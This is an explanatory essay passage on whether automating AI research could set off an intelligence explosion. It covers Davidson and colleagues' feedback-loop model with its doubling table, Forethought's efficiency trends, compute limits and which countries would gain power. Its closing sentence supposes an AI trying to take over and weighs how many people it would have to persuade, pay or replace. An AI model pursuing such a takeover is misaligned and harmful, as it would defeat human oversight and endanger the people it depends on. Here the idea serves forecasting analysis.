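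Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software work first, because AI companies have the necessary data and can test the results on their own computers. Chip design will probably come later. Experienced researchers at other companies pass much of the knowledge it requires to their apprentices, so AI developers have less data to train on. Automating the physical work in chip factories would also require advanced robots.

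Whether any of these loops speeds up depends on how much progress each increase in research effort produces. Suppose that doubling the total research done so far produces *r* doublings in the quality of AI software, and that better software does research proportionally faster. Then each doubling in quality takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is greater than 1, the doublings get faster. If it is less than 1, they get slower.

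For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what these values would mean in this simple model if the first doubling took one month. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times better.

| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 61% | 2.5 months |
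| 1.2 | 89% | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 100% | 10 months |
| 0.4 | 283% | About 1,500 years |

The calculation leaves out training time and improvements in hardware, so none of these times is a forecast. But the estimate's range includes both an explosion within a few months and almost no progress. We could not tell which to expect just from knowing that an AI excels at AI research.

Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software progress alone would accelerate at about 50%. They raise it to 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and to 90% if it can automate chip production as well. They say the overall chances are lower because these figures set aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

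The evidence for such estimates comes from past gains in efficiency. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects several examples, all of which measure how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell:

- For image recognition, the computing power needed to run a system halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017.
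- For translation, the computing power needed for training halved every four to six months.
- For language models, the computing power needed for training halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a likely range of five to 14 months.

Forethought settles on about six months for language models. It compares this rate with growth in the number of researchers and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which favors acceleration. But in another study it cites, about half of the algorithm families had hardly improved in decades. The record also comes from years when AI researchers had increasing computing power for experiments, so it gives only indirect evidence about what far more digital researchers could do with a fixed number of chips.

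The report notes that a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments a project can run at once, and that training each new generation of AI could still take months. Forethought replies that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs would also need less computing power, so both could become faster over time. That is plausible, but if a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, a developer can either train the same model in half the time or train a more capable model in the same time. A developer that always chooses the more capable model will still wait months for each one.

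The effect of even very large gains in computing on particular tasks may be hard to predict. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software improvements could multiply effective compute by about ten trillion before reaching physical limits. If past trends continued, this would produce about four jumps in ability, each as large as the one from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to its successor GPT-3. GPT-3 could write working code and hold a conversation, which GPT-2 mostly could not. But one cannot tell from the size of a jump which of Bostrom's tasks the next model will be good at, or how far it will outdo its rivals.

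The loops also depend on different companies and countries, which affects who would gain power. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion based on software alone to favor whoever owns the AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. One that depends on better chips would give some power to other countries in the supply chain, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that requires new factories would spread power across a broader industrial base and might heavily involve China and the Gulf states. An AI that tried to take over while it still depended on all these companies and governments would have to persuade, pay or replace many more people than one that needed only the computers it already ran on.
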